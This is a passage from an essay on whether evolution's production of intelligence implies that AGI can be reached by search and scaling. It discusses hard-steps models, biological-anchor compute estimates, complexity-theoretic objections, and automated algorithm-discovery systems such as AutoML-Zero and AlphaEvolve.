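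The model also doesn't account for one kind of bad luck. Some kind of nervous system might evolve quickly on almost every planet, but usually one that can't scale and that fills the available niches before a better one can appear. Very few planets would then produce intelligence, but those that did would show an ordinary timetable. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could get stuck in a similar way, though people can abandon one approach and try another more easily than evolution can. LeCun's complaint is roughly that the industry has gotten stuck this way on language models.

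Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. The five most popular candidates are spaced about 0.84 billion years apart on average, as expected under the hard-steps model: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Carter had said it was hard to think of any reason why our arrival should have been delayed, but Mills and colleagues offer one. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, when 91% of the Earth's history had passed. Intelligence could have been quite likely to evolve once there was enough oxygen.

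A step that seems to have happened only once may not have been improbable. The first organisms to take it may have left no room for rivals, or the rivals may have died out. For example, the ancestors of plants and algae acquired their photosynthetic structures from bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. Then they realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know they had existed.

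Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, a defence from later in 2025, argues that the model also gives the simplest explanation of why we see no aliens. That is a reasonable point in its favour, but the hard step could be something unrelated to brains, such as the origin of life.

The environmental explanation helps the argument about AI, because building AI doesn't require the two billion years that oxygen took to build up. Overall, Shulman and Bostrom think that SIA strongly supports the premise that intelligence isn't hard to evolve, and that SSA gives it mixed and perhaps moderate support. That seems fair, and the support is strongest for the stretch of evolution that matters most to engineers, from the first nervous systems to animals like crows.

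### The argument from evolutionary algorithms

The other version of the argument relies on genetic algorithms, which are programs that imitate natural selection. Such a program tests a population of candidate designs, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats. If intelligence isn't hard for evolution to produce, and computers will soon be fast enough to repeat all the selection our ancestors went through, then people can produce human-level AI this way without knowing how it works.

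Whether computers will be fast enough is a question of arithmetic. Shulman and Bostrom assume that running the brains takes most of the computation, because each candidate has to learn and act before a program can evaluate it. They estimate that there are 10¹⁹ insects in the world and generously give each one the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which makes 10²⁴ neurons. They multiply this by ten to include all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. Humans add little to the total, because before farming they had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

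A very simple computer model of a neuron takes about 1,000 floating-point operations (FLOP) to simulate one second. Running 10²⁵ of these models in real time would take 10²⁸ FLOP per second. To replay a billion years in one year, the computer would have to run a billion times faster, at 10³⁷ FLOP per second.

More detailed neuron models raise the figure, and models that simulate whole groups of neurons at once lower it. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. Their stated inputs give the top of that range but not the bottom:

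| Neuron model | FLOP per second per neuron | FLOP per second for the whole replay |
|---|---|---|
| Most abstract | 1 | 10³⁴ |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Most detailed | 12 billion | 10⁴⁴ |

The lowest figure that follows from the inputs is 10³⁴, a thousand times the published 10³¹, and this correction strengthens the conclusion. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and computing power was growing tenfold about every 6.7 years. At that rate, computers would reach 10³¹ after a century, 10³⁴ after about 120 years and 10³⁷ after about 140.

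An engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste, though:

- Evolution spent much of its effort on other things, such as the chemistry of cells and the endless contest between immune systems and parasites.
- Intelligence often didn't pay. Brains use a lot of energy and take time to mature, and learning is of little use to an animal that will soon be eaten.
- Evolution gets stuck on designs that are better than all their neighbours but far from the best. An engineer could provide a series of gradually harder tests to lead the search past them.
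- Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring, and evolution can't use what happened with one mutation to predict the effect of a similar one.
- A short test can show that a candidate is bad, without simulating its whole life.

Shulman and Bostrom say these savings could be 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, and that they know of no good way to choose between them.

The estimate also leaves out some requirements. Evolution took place in a real physical world, whereas a programmer has to simulate a realistic one. Robots could evolve in the real world instead, but only at normal speed, so important stretches of evolution might take millions of years. If intelligence takes so much luck that it evolves on very few planets, the program would also have to simulate many planets. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the computation can be reduced enough for this version of the argument to succeed. They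 were probably right about literal replays of evolution, though nobody has needed to run one.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Eight years later, Cotra (2020) included a similar calculation in a well-known forecast, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, if developers used the methods of 2020. She also estimated when they could afford that computation. Because nobody had built such a system, she based her estimates of the computation on several quantities from biology, which she called anchors.

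The **lifetime anchor** is based on the computation a human brain performs while growing up. Cotra assumed that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and takes a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach its peak, for a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. She multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because people usually make things less efficiently than nature does and partly because children may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language. She still thought the result was too low, because if training took so little compute, some company would probably have done it already. She therefore reduced the probability of the smallest figures, which moved her median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

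The **genome anchor** assumes that a model needs only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, about 750 million, but runs on about ten times as much computation as a brain. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains, and that researchers might do the same. But a genome can be judged only after an animal has lived for a while, so each trial in Cotra's calculation covers one to 32 years of simulated experience. This gives about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra was sceptical because each adjustable number would have to take part in millions of operations at every step, compared with at most about 100 in an ordinary network, and nobody knew how to design such a model.

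The **evolution anchor** covers all the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra took the nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical ancestor. About 10²¹ nematodes, each performing 10,000 FLOP per second, together perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second, slightly more than all living humans combined. Over 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom's simplest neuron model gives about 3 × 10⁴⁴, mostly because they assume a thousand times as much activity at any one moment.

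Cotra gave most weight to three **neural network anchors**. For all three, Cotra assumed a network somewhat larger than a brain, with a number of weights typical for its size, and used the trend in existing models to estimate how much training data it would need. The anchors differ in how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well, from seconds to years.

Most of Anthropic's frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, far below any of her medians. But her figures are for the methods of 2020. If methods became three times as efficient every year, six years of progress would make each operation about 730 times as useful:

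| Anchor | Weight | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Compared with a run of 10²⁶ FLOP | After six years of better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 100 times | A seventh |
| Neural network, short tasks | 15% | 10³¹ | 100,000 times | 140 times |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 30 million times | 40,000 times |
| Neural network, medium tasks | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 300 million times | 400,000 times |
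| Neural network, long tasks | 20% | 10³⁸ | A trillion times | 1.4 billion times |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁵ times | 1.4 trillion times |

The weights come from Epoch AI's summary of the forecast. The remaining 10% is for the possibility that all the anchors are too low.

By this rough estimate, a 2026 model has passed only the lifetime anchor. Models at this level have proved famous theorems but don't yet match people at everything, so we can't tell which anchor will prove closest. The evolution anchor already looks far too high as a prediction. If evolution ran at 10²⁵ FLOP per second, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP corresponds to ten seconds of evolution. Cotra had already noticed this with AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Its training used less computation than one second of evolution, so if engineers were only as efficient as evolution, it should have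 been about as capable as the first tiny jellyfish-like animals.

Cotra's overall forecast had a median of about 2050. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judges this to be about 20 years too late compared with what forecasters now expect. It finds that she was close on spending and the price of computation, and that her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She relied on a study of image recognition, where the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, and assumed slower progress of about 30% a year for transformative AI. The retrospective puts the true rate at about 200% a year, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year rather than the 3.6-fold her assumptions implied.

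Cotra warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. When John Crox put newer figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the predicted date for AGI moved to 2030. That doesn't prove the anchors right, because AGI hasn't arrived and the choice of anchors may have been lucky, according to the retrospective.

### Yudkowsky's objection to counting biological computation

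Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that the whole method is mistaken. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they also use computation in completely different ways, so a count of the brain's operations is no better as a guide. In his view, it only seems better because we know less about how brains compute than about how they use energy.

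The essay is an imaginary conversation with earlier forecasters. In 1988, Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second, and he expected strong AI around 2010, when supercomputers would be that fast. By 2012, the fastest supercomputer was a thousand times faster than his estimate for the brain, and there was no AGI. Other people then estimated the total computation in evolution at about 10⁴³ operations. Yudkowsky says it was obvious even at the time that this was far too high an estimate for AGI, because replaying evolution is what someone with no idea how to design a mind would do, and people were bound to have some ideas.

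In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. He doubted that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could stand in for new knowledge. He pointed out that if better methods halved the computing power needed every two or three years, the methods of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the computing power AlphaGo used.

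One reply is a post on the blog Cold Takes titled *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If the evolution anchor is only a ceiling, it doesn't matter that engineers are likely to find a method that needs less compute. This is a good defence of the anchor, although even the ceiling depends on the assumptions that our ancestors weren't extraordinarily lucky and that simulating their surroundings would take little compute. It is a weaker defence of Cotra's median of 2050, which was a more specific claim.

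Yudkowsky's conclusion has held up better than his reasons. He expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra forecast, partly because he thought researchers would find a new paradigm if the current one was too slow. The Astral Codex Ten retrospective agrees that Cotra's forecast was too late, but finds that no such paradigm has appeared and that effective compute has remained a useful measure. It describes reasoning models as a noticeable change that falls short of what Yudkowsky had in mind, though Amodei would call them a new paradigm.

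Yudkowsky doesn't reject the basic evolution argument. He thinks AGI will come eventually, partly because human brains show the problem has a solution.

### Byrnes's objection that people design learning algorithms

Moravec's comparison with flight can also count against the evolution argument. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes points out that the Wright brothers studied soaring birds but did not breed generations of flying machines and keep the best. Engineers normally try to understand how something works, build it, test it and improve it. Byrnes expects them to create AGI the same way.

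Byrnes, like Genewein and colleagues, prefers to compare the genome with source code. A lifetime of learning then corresponds to the training run, and evolution to the researchers who write the code. He argues against a popular comparison between evolution and gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights. Both are automatic searches. Evolution produced the human brain, and gradient descent produces a trained model. The comparison implies that training will one day produce a model that is an AGI by itself, and whose way of learning nobody designed.

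His main reason is that automatic search suits some problems much better than others. It works well for programs that are very complicated but quick to run, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Nobody could write down everything that makes a truck look like a truck, but a computer can test such a program thousands of times a second. A learning algorithm, by contrast, works by fairly simple principles, so people can design it, but a single test may take weeks on a supercomputer. Byrnes says that people invented every well-known learning algorithm, and that automatic searches have at most adjusted a few settings.

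One objection is that if people can design a learning algorithm for AGI, they should have done so by now. Byrnes answers that nobody had GPT-3 in 2015 because nobody had yet invented the transformer, and he expects better algorithms to follow. Another objection is that evolution needed billions of years, so the algorithm can't be simple. He replies that a good learning algorithm also needs a large enough brain, suitable rewards and a culture to learn from. Early humans had little reason to share ideas or listen to them until others were doing both, whereas AI developers can start with a library.

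The best counterexample, which Byrnes himself mentions, is GPT-3's ability to learn from its prompt. Gradient descent found this ability without a programmer having to write it. Byrnes didn't think this was the right kind of learning for AGI, because the model can't keep building on what it learns. But models have since become much better at learning from their prompts, and developers achieved this without needing as much computation as evolution did, because gradient descent doesn't have to try changes at random.

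If learning in context is enough, an automatic search will have discovered the crucial learning algorithm, much as evolution did. Otherwise, people will have to invent the algorithm themselves, knowing from evolution only that one exists.

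## Is the space of possible algorithms too large to search?

Knowing that an algorithm exists is little help to someone who doesn't know where to look for it. There are far more possible programs than anyone could ever test, so researchers who don't understand intelligence may have almost no chance of hitting on the right one. Step by step, the objection is:

1. There are 2ⁿ different strings of n bits, and any n-bit program for intelligence is one of them.
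2. Only a minute share of those strings would produce intelligence.
3. Without a theory of intelligence, a searcher can't tell which failed attempts came closest.
4. The searcher therefore has to try candidates blindly, and will almost certainly never succeed.

A minimal program for training a language model might be 100,000 bytes, or 800,000 bits, long. There are about 10²⁴⁰'⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length. This number overstates the difficulty of the search, because a programmer can rename variables or reorder lines without changing what a program does. A commenter on the online essay *Computation complexity of AGI design* also points out that a searcher needs any program that works, not the shortest one. If one string in 2ᵏ works, blind search takes about 2ᵏ attempts on average, however long the strings are. But even if k were only 1,000, no computer could make that many attempts.

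The first two steps are therefore sound enough, and the objection depends on the third, because the size of the space matters much less if failed attempts give clues.

### How far blind search could have taken evolution

In his 2004 book *What Is Thought?*, the computer scientist Eric Baum made a rough estimate of how many creatures have ever lived on Earth, counting each as one trial in evolution's search. Shulman and Bostrom give his range as 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰. A blind search with that many trials could find a particular string of only 100 to 133 bits, since 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰ and 2¹³³ is about 10⁴⁰. At two bits per letter, that is 50 to 66 letters of DNA, about a tenth of the 552 letters that encode the small brain protein RHEB.

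The genome is far longer than that. Baum estimated that the human genome contains perhaps 10 MB (80 million bits) of effective information, according to Palermo's (2020) review of the book. Baum concluded that evolution could not have found our genome by brute force.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that Baum counted creatures on only one planet. More planets would add little, because a thousand times as many attempts adds only ten bits. A trillion trillion planets like ours would add 80 bits, and finding all 80 million bits by blind search would take a number of planets with about 24 million digits. Evolution must have found nearly all of the genome by something other than blind search.

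Luck could still have supplied a small part of the algorithm. Shulman and Bostrom use odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for "hard intelligence", which is equivalent to finding about 3,300 bits, or roughly 400 bytes, by pure chance. In an infinite universe, that would happen somewhere. *Computation complexity of AGI design* hypothesizes that human intelligence combines an "easy" module, which natural selection could improve gradually, with a "hard" one that appeared by luck in a chimpanzee-like ancestor. If so, engineers could not repeat the luck and would have to copy the hard module from the brain.

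One commenter replied that chimpanzees already show self-awareness and problem-solving, so the lucky step would have to be older. There is no direct evidence that such a module arose at any time, but 400 bytes is so little that comparing human and ape genomes can't rule it out.

### Why partial success matters more than size

Evolution keeps what works and builds on it. *Evolution and the structure of learning agents* (Raj, 2012) gives a simple formula for how much this helps. Suppose a design needs C correct bits, and a creature gains an advantage each time it gets another R of them right. The search tries all 2ᴿ versions of the next R bits, keeps the best and moves on. It has C/R stages, so it tests 2ᴿ × C/R candidates in total.

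Raj assumes a design of 400 million bits, a figure within the range of estimates for the useful information in the human genome. How many candidates evolution must test then depends almost entirely on R:

| Bits that must be right at the same time | Candidates tested |
|---|---|
| 1 | 800 million |
| 10 | 40 billion |
| 30 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 100 | 5 × 10³⁶ |
| All 400 million | About 10¹²⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ |

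With Baum's number of creatures, evolution could have found the whole design as long as no stage needed more than about 77 to 111 bits at once. Blind search with the same number of creatures would have found only 100 to 133 bits in total. So each stage can be hard to find, as long as selection preserves its result before the next stage begins.

Raj also estimates how long this would take. He assumes that a complete agent needs 25 years to show what it can learn, that simpler agents need proportionally less, and that a billion agents live at once. With R at 30, evolution takes 170 million years. The estimate leaves out sex, which would speed up evolution.

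Raj thinks an agent can learn efficiently only if it starts with suitable building blocks, and that it can get new ones only through slow trial and error. If he is right, an AI couldn't rapidly design ever better successors. But he presents these principles as hypotheses and doesn't prove them. His arithmetic also assumes that nobody can predict which changes will help, though engineers often can.

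The mathematician Gregory Chaitin compared three kinds of search in *Proving Darwin* (2012). In his model, an organism is a program that computes a single whole number, and a larger number means a fitter organism. Improvement never runs out, because there is always a cleverer way to name a larger number. Each mutation is itself a random program that rewrites the organism, and every extra bit in the mutation makes it half as likely. Chaitin asked how many mutations it takes to match the best program of N bits:

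| Kind of search | Mutations needed | With N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive: try everything, keep nothing | About 2ᴺ | 10³⁰ |
| Cumulative: random changes, keep improvements | Between N² and N³ | 10,000 to 1 million |
| Directed: always choose the best change | About N | 100 |

Cumulative search works so well because the helpful mutation at each of the N stages is only about log₂ N bits long, so random attempts find it after roughly N tries or slightly more. This makes evolution much closer in speed to intelligent design than to exhaustive search. For a design of 500 million bits, N³ is about 10²⁶, well below Baum's lowest count.

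But Chaitin's model makes the evolutionary search easier in two ways. Some mutated programs run forever without producing a number, and the model relies on an oracle to identify them, which no computer can do in general. The model also guarantees that a short helpful mutation always exists, which sceptics doubt is true for intelligence.

Whether such steps exist depends on the problem. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant studied this in *Evolvability* (2009). He calls a class of problems evolvable if a population can reach a nearly perfect solution when selection depends only on how well each candidate performs. The population size and the number of generations needed must grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

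A lamp controlled by a secret subset of 100 switches illustrates the difference. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets. If the lamp lights only when every switch in the subset is on, a guess that includes some of the right switches can do better than one that includes none. Valiant proved that rules of this kind are evolvable if all switch settings are equally common.

Now suppose the lamp lights when an odd number of the secret switches are on. A guess that is wrong about even one switch will be right exactly half the time, no better than a coin toss. No guess does better than that until it is entirely correct, so selection has no partial progress to favor and the rule is not evolvable. But someone who notices that the rule amounts to a set of simultaneous equations can solve it from little more than 100 observations.

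The search space is the same size in both versions, so size can't be what makes the second one hard. The second version is also a good model of what the new-ideas side fears. If intelligence is like the second lamp, years of small improvements will bring nobody closer to building it, and a single insight will solve the problem. The steady improvement of AI suggests that much of intelligence isn't like this, though some missing part of it could be.

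### What prior knowledge is worth

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search method that needs only a quick way to check answers, not a theory of the problem. It runs all possible programs side by side, and each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the computing time. If a k-bit program can find the answer in t seconds, Levin's method finds it in about 2ᵏ × t seconds.

For any given type of problem, no method is faster than Levin's search by more than a constant factor, but that constant is enormous. If a program solves the problem in one second, Levin's search takes about 12 days to find it if it is 20 bits long, and 4 × 10²² years if it is 100 bits long. The method also requires a quick check, which intelligence lacks because it may take months to find out how good a learner is.

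Prior knowledge makes the search easier by making useful programs shorter or more probable. A programmer with a good library can write in ten lines what would otherwise take a thousand. A language model trained on code helps even more, because it gives high probability to sensible programs and almost none to gibberish.

A modest improvement in a model's knowledge can make a hopeless search easy. Suppose the right program is 1,000 tokens long and there are 50,000 possible tokens. A blind search has to get about 15,600 bits right. A model that assigns each correct token a probability of 99% will write the whole program about once in 23,000 attempts. At 90%, it would need about 6 × 10⁴⁵ attempts, more than Baum's highest estimate of the number of creatures that have ever lived.

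The model's knowledge comes largely from programs that people wrote, often with a good understanding of what they were doing. A search that uses the model therefore relies on thousands of earlier insights, even if nobody adds a new one. This makes the choice between search and insight less clear than it seems.

A search method can't be expected to beat random guessing without some prior assumption about the problem. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice do equally well, averaged over every possible problem. By that measure, natural selection does no better than random guessing or a method that deliberately chooses the worst-looking option.

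This happens because most possible problems have no pattern. There are about a million strings of 20 bits, and about 2^1,000,000 ways to label them all good or bad. Nearly all of these labelings are as patternless as a million coin tosses, so finding one good string doesn't help locate the next. Another commenter on *Computation complexity of AGI design* observed that no method beats brute force on problems like this, but that real problems are full of usable information. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat if one pixel changes.

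The theorems therefore rule out a method that is best at everything, which nobody needs. They don't show that intelligence is hard to find in our world. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) even lists "free lunch" results for some settings, including continuous search spaces and competitors that evolve together. But the theorems do count against a careless version of the scaling argument, because someone or something must supply assumptions that suit the world, however much compute is available.

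### A proof that learning to be human-like is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the objection more formally in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a kind of computation, and therefore that a suitable program exists, but they claim that no practical method can find it by learning from human behaviour.

In the thought experiment, an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, without errors or bias. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her program must fit in a fixed amount of memory, and it only needs to choose human-like behaviour noticeably more often than chance. If a situation offers eight options and people might choose either of two, chance is 25%. She doesn't have to succeed every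 time she tries to build such a program, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

The proof is by contradiction and uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers and has to say whether some short, fast program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The puzzle guarantees that one of these is true.

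Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could give it the puzzle's examples as if they were human behaviour, run it several times and test the resulting programs on new examples. If the best one beat chance by a noticeable margin, a perfect program must exist; otherwise, there probably isn't one. Her method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly. But the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of difficult problems. Most computer scientists believe no such methods exist.

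Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will at best be a "decoy" that looks human in casual tests but fails rigorous ones. They add that engineers can't avoid this intractability by building one ability at a time, because combining the abilities would then be intractable.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem with examples drawn from human behaviour, but their proof allows examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew, but it doesn't show that a fast method can't learn human behaviour.

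Guerzhoy illustrates the gap by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that computers can't learn to label those photographs, which they have done since 2012. It would even rule out learning whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey.

Human behaviour has a great deal of structure, which makes it easier to learn than the worst case on which the argument is based. A record of chess games, for example, contains only legal moves, apart from mistakes. The argument does apply to sources that are unlearnable in practice, such as a cryptographic function designed to hide any connection between its inputs and outputs.

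A repaired proof would need to define human behaviour mathematically and show that its particular structure doesn't make it easier to learn. It would also have to account for inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that make a learner better at some things than others. Networks designed for images, for example, learn easily from photographs. One possible repair starts from the idea that people can carry out any algorithm, including unlearnable ones. Guerzhoy doubts that they can do this in their heads. If they use pen and paper, their intermediate steps can become part of the data, which may make the algorithm much easier to learn.

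His objection succeeds, but it leaves the original question open because, as he says, nobody has proved that human behaviour is learnable either. Language models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, which is encouraging evidence that it is. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their theorem concerns how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so success on simple ones doesn't refute it. But NP-hardness doesn't show exactly how fast the difficulty grows, or that it becomes unmanageable at the human scale.

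The theorem is also about imitating people, whereas a superintelligence has to outperform them. A program that proves theorems no mathematician could prove would fail Dr. Ingenia's test in mathematics, but nobody would consider that a defect.

### Searching for weights and searching for learning algorithms

Developers already search a vast space whenever they train a model. A trillion weights at two bytes each have 2 to the power of 16 trillion possible settings, yet training routinely finds good ones. In the worst case, this search is very hard. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) cites a 1992 proof by Blum and Rivest that, even for a network with just two hidden units and one output, deciding whether any weights classify a given set of examples correctly is NP-hard. Developers still train networks billions of times larger, because ordinary data aren't the worst case and large networks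 have many good settings.

The main reason for this success is the gradient, which shows how a slight change in each weight would affect the error. Measuring it by changing one weight at a time would take a trillion extra runs of the network. Backpropagation, the standard method, computes it for all the weights at once, with roughly three times the computation of a single run. Natural selection has nothing comparable, since a parent gets no information from its children's deaths about which letters of its DNA to change.

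The space of learning algorithms is much smaller, but in some ways harder to search. A small change to a program often breaks it, so there may be no gradient to follow. Each test also takes a lot of compute. If judging one algorithm takes a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP, a total of 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for a million tests. With a million tests, a blind search can try every combination of only about 20 bits, which is less than three characters of code.

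Smaller tests use less compute but can mislead. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so researchers who tested only tiny models might have underrated it.

The two kinds of search can overlap. Clune (2019) describes networks that learn within a single task by changing their internal activity while their weights stay fixed. The weights then act as a learning algorithm, which an outer training process can improve using gradients. GPT-3's ability to learn from its prompt arose in a similar way.

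### What automated searches have found

AutoML-Zero, a search that Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published in 2020, started with very little human knowledge. Its programs had three parts: one to set up memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from examples. The programs began empty, and the search built them up through random changes and selection, using basic mathematical operations such as adding numbers or multiplying matrices.

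Even for some trivial tasks, only about one program in 10¹² in the search space worked. The researchers compensated by testing thousands of programs per second on each processor core. The search rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent. On a simplified task of telling two kinds of picture apart, its best program scored about 84%, compared with about 82% for a simple human-designed network.

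This is good evidence that selection can find a real learning algorithm without starting from a description of one. But it found an algorithm that people had known for decades, and the tasks were small enough to run thousands of tests a second. The researchers had also decided in advance that a program should have separate parts for predicting and learning.

In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021), John Co-Reyes and colleagues narrowed the space by searching only for the formula that measures a learner's error and writing the rest of the program themselves. The formula could hold only about 100 bits of information. One search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which a learner corrects earlier predictions using later ones. The researchers had designed the space to include existing methods such as this one.

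Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in Nature in 2025. They searched over the weights of a "meta-network", which takes a record of an agent's play as input and outputs how the agent should update its choices and predictions. Some of those predictions had no meaning assigned in advance, so the search could also determine what was useful to predict. The researchers trained many agents on different games and used gradients to adjust the meta-network so that the agents learned better.

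One version trained on 57 Atari games, using 1,024 specialised processor cores for 64 hours, or about 65,000 core-hours. On those games, the resulting rule outperformed the best human-designed rules, including the one behind DeepMind's MuZero. It also outperformed published methods on games not used in training.

That makes it much stronger evidence than AutoML-Zero, because the machine improved on the experts at their own task. The researchers still supplied the neural networks, gradient descent, the general form of the rule and some standard predictions, such as how much reward an action will bring. The search improved a learning rule inside a framework that took people decades to develop, which looks more like refinement than a paradigm shift.

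AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind in 2025, searches over code. People provide a starting program and an automatic test. Language models propose changes, the system runs the new programs, and the best ones go into the next round of prompts. The space includes nearly any program, but because the models were trained on code, they are far more likely to propose sensible changes than nonsensical ones. Thousands of proposals can therefore be enough, whereas FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system with a weaker language model, needed millions.

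AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method for this case, from 1969, needed 49. A program AlphaEvolve produced for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. AlphaEvolve also sped up an operation used to train Gemini, Google's language model, by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

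These are real gains on problems with precise scores. The 1% saving is also a small example of AI speeding up AI development. But a faster matrix multiplication gives the same answer as a slower one, so we can't infer much from it about whether such a system could find a fundamentally better way to learn.

A search that can save its progress can find much longer results than a blind search. Suppose a computer-checked proof has 50,000 lines and each line involves ten bits of choice. The proof then contains 500,000 bits, thousands of times more than Baum's creatures could have found by blind search. But a computer can check each intermediate result, so a search can keep the correct ones and build on them, much as evolution does. The size of the space alone therefore doesn't put such a proof out of reach.

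Proofs are unusually convenient to search for, though, because a lemma that has been certified as correct stays correct. Nobody can certify in the same way that half a learning algorithm is a step towards superintelligence.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed automating the whole search. He contrasts this with the "manual" approach, in which researchers invent the components of intelligence one at a time and eventually combine them. His incomplete list of possible components has nearly 60 entries, from attention to curiosity. There are more than 10¹⁷ ways just to choose which of them to include, and many components work well only alongside certain others.

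An AI-generating algorithm would find the components itself. It would have three parts, which Clune calls pillars:

- **Architectures:** a search for better network designs.
- **Learning algorithms:** a search for better ways to learn.
- **Environments:** a search for the right tasks, in the right order, for an agent to learn from.

Clune has two reasons for optimism. Evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, so an approach of this kind can work. And in the history of AI, as Sutton also argued, learned solutions have tended to replace hand-designed ones. By 2019, automated searches had also found some of the best network designs for recognising images. Clune thought his approach would probably reach general AI first, but he was very uncertain.

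Clune considers environments the hardest of the three. An agent that plays against itself may become brilliant at Go, but playing Go won't teach it to drive or write poetry. Rewarding intelligence directly doesn't solve this, because the reward may give no guidance. Clune borrows an example from the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who imagine breeding bacteria for their scores on IQ tests. Every bacterium scores zero, so selection can't favor any of them over the others.

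Rewarding progress toward a goal can also lead a search away from it. Someone who wanted a microwave oven centuries ago and paid inventors for faster ways to heat food would have got better stoves. The microwave oven actually came from radar, which nobody had developed for cooking. If the route to superintelligence is similarly indirect, a search that always keeps the highest-scoring model could get stuck on a good design and never find a better one.

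The comparison with bacteria has become less worrying since 2019. Today's models get partial scores on nearly every test of reasoning and knowledge, so a search that starts from them can detect small improvements. The comparison with microwave ovens still applies. Clune expected the manual approach to produce the more useful systems for some time, and almost all useful systems still use the transformer, which people designed. A replacement might perform worse than the transformer at first, as neural networks once performed worse than hand-designed vision systems, and a search guided only by current scores would discard it.

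## How much recent progress came from compute and how much from ideas

Developers have relied on the transformer for nine years, and the models they build with it have improved enormously. Some of the improvement came from much more training compute, and some from better methods and data. The split matters to forecasters because companies plan their spending on chips years ahead but cannot plan when new ideas will arrive.

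### Splitting a gain into two factors

Researchers usually collect models whose training compute and test scores they know, then fit a formula such as

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute) + c × year

Here b is the number of points that ten times the compute adds for models of the same age, and c is the number that a year of better methods adds for models with the same compute.

Suppose b is 10, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. A model scores 40, and two years later its successor uses 17 times the compute and scores 61. With the old methods, the extra compute would have added about 12 points, so the other 9 must come from better methods. Those 9 points are about equal to the gain from an eightfold increase in compute, because 10 to the power of 0.9 is roughly 8. Effective compute has grown 17 × 8, or 136-fold. Since the two factors multiply, their shares depend on their logarithms,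 which are proportional to the points each added. Compute supplied 12 of the 21 points, or 57%, and methods supplied 43%.

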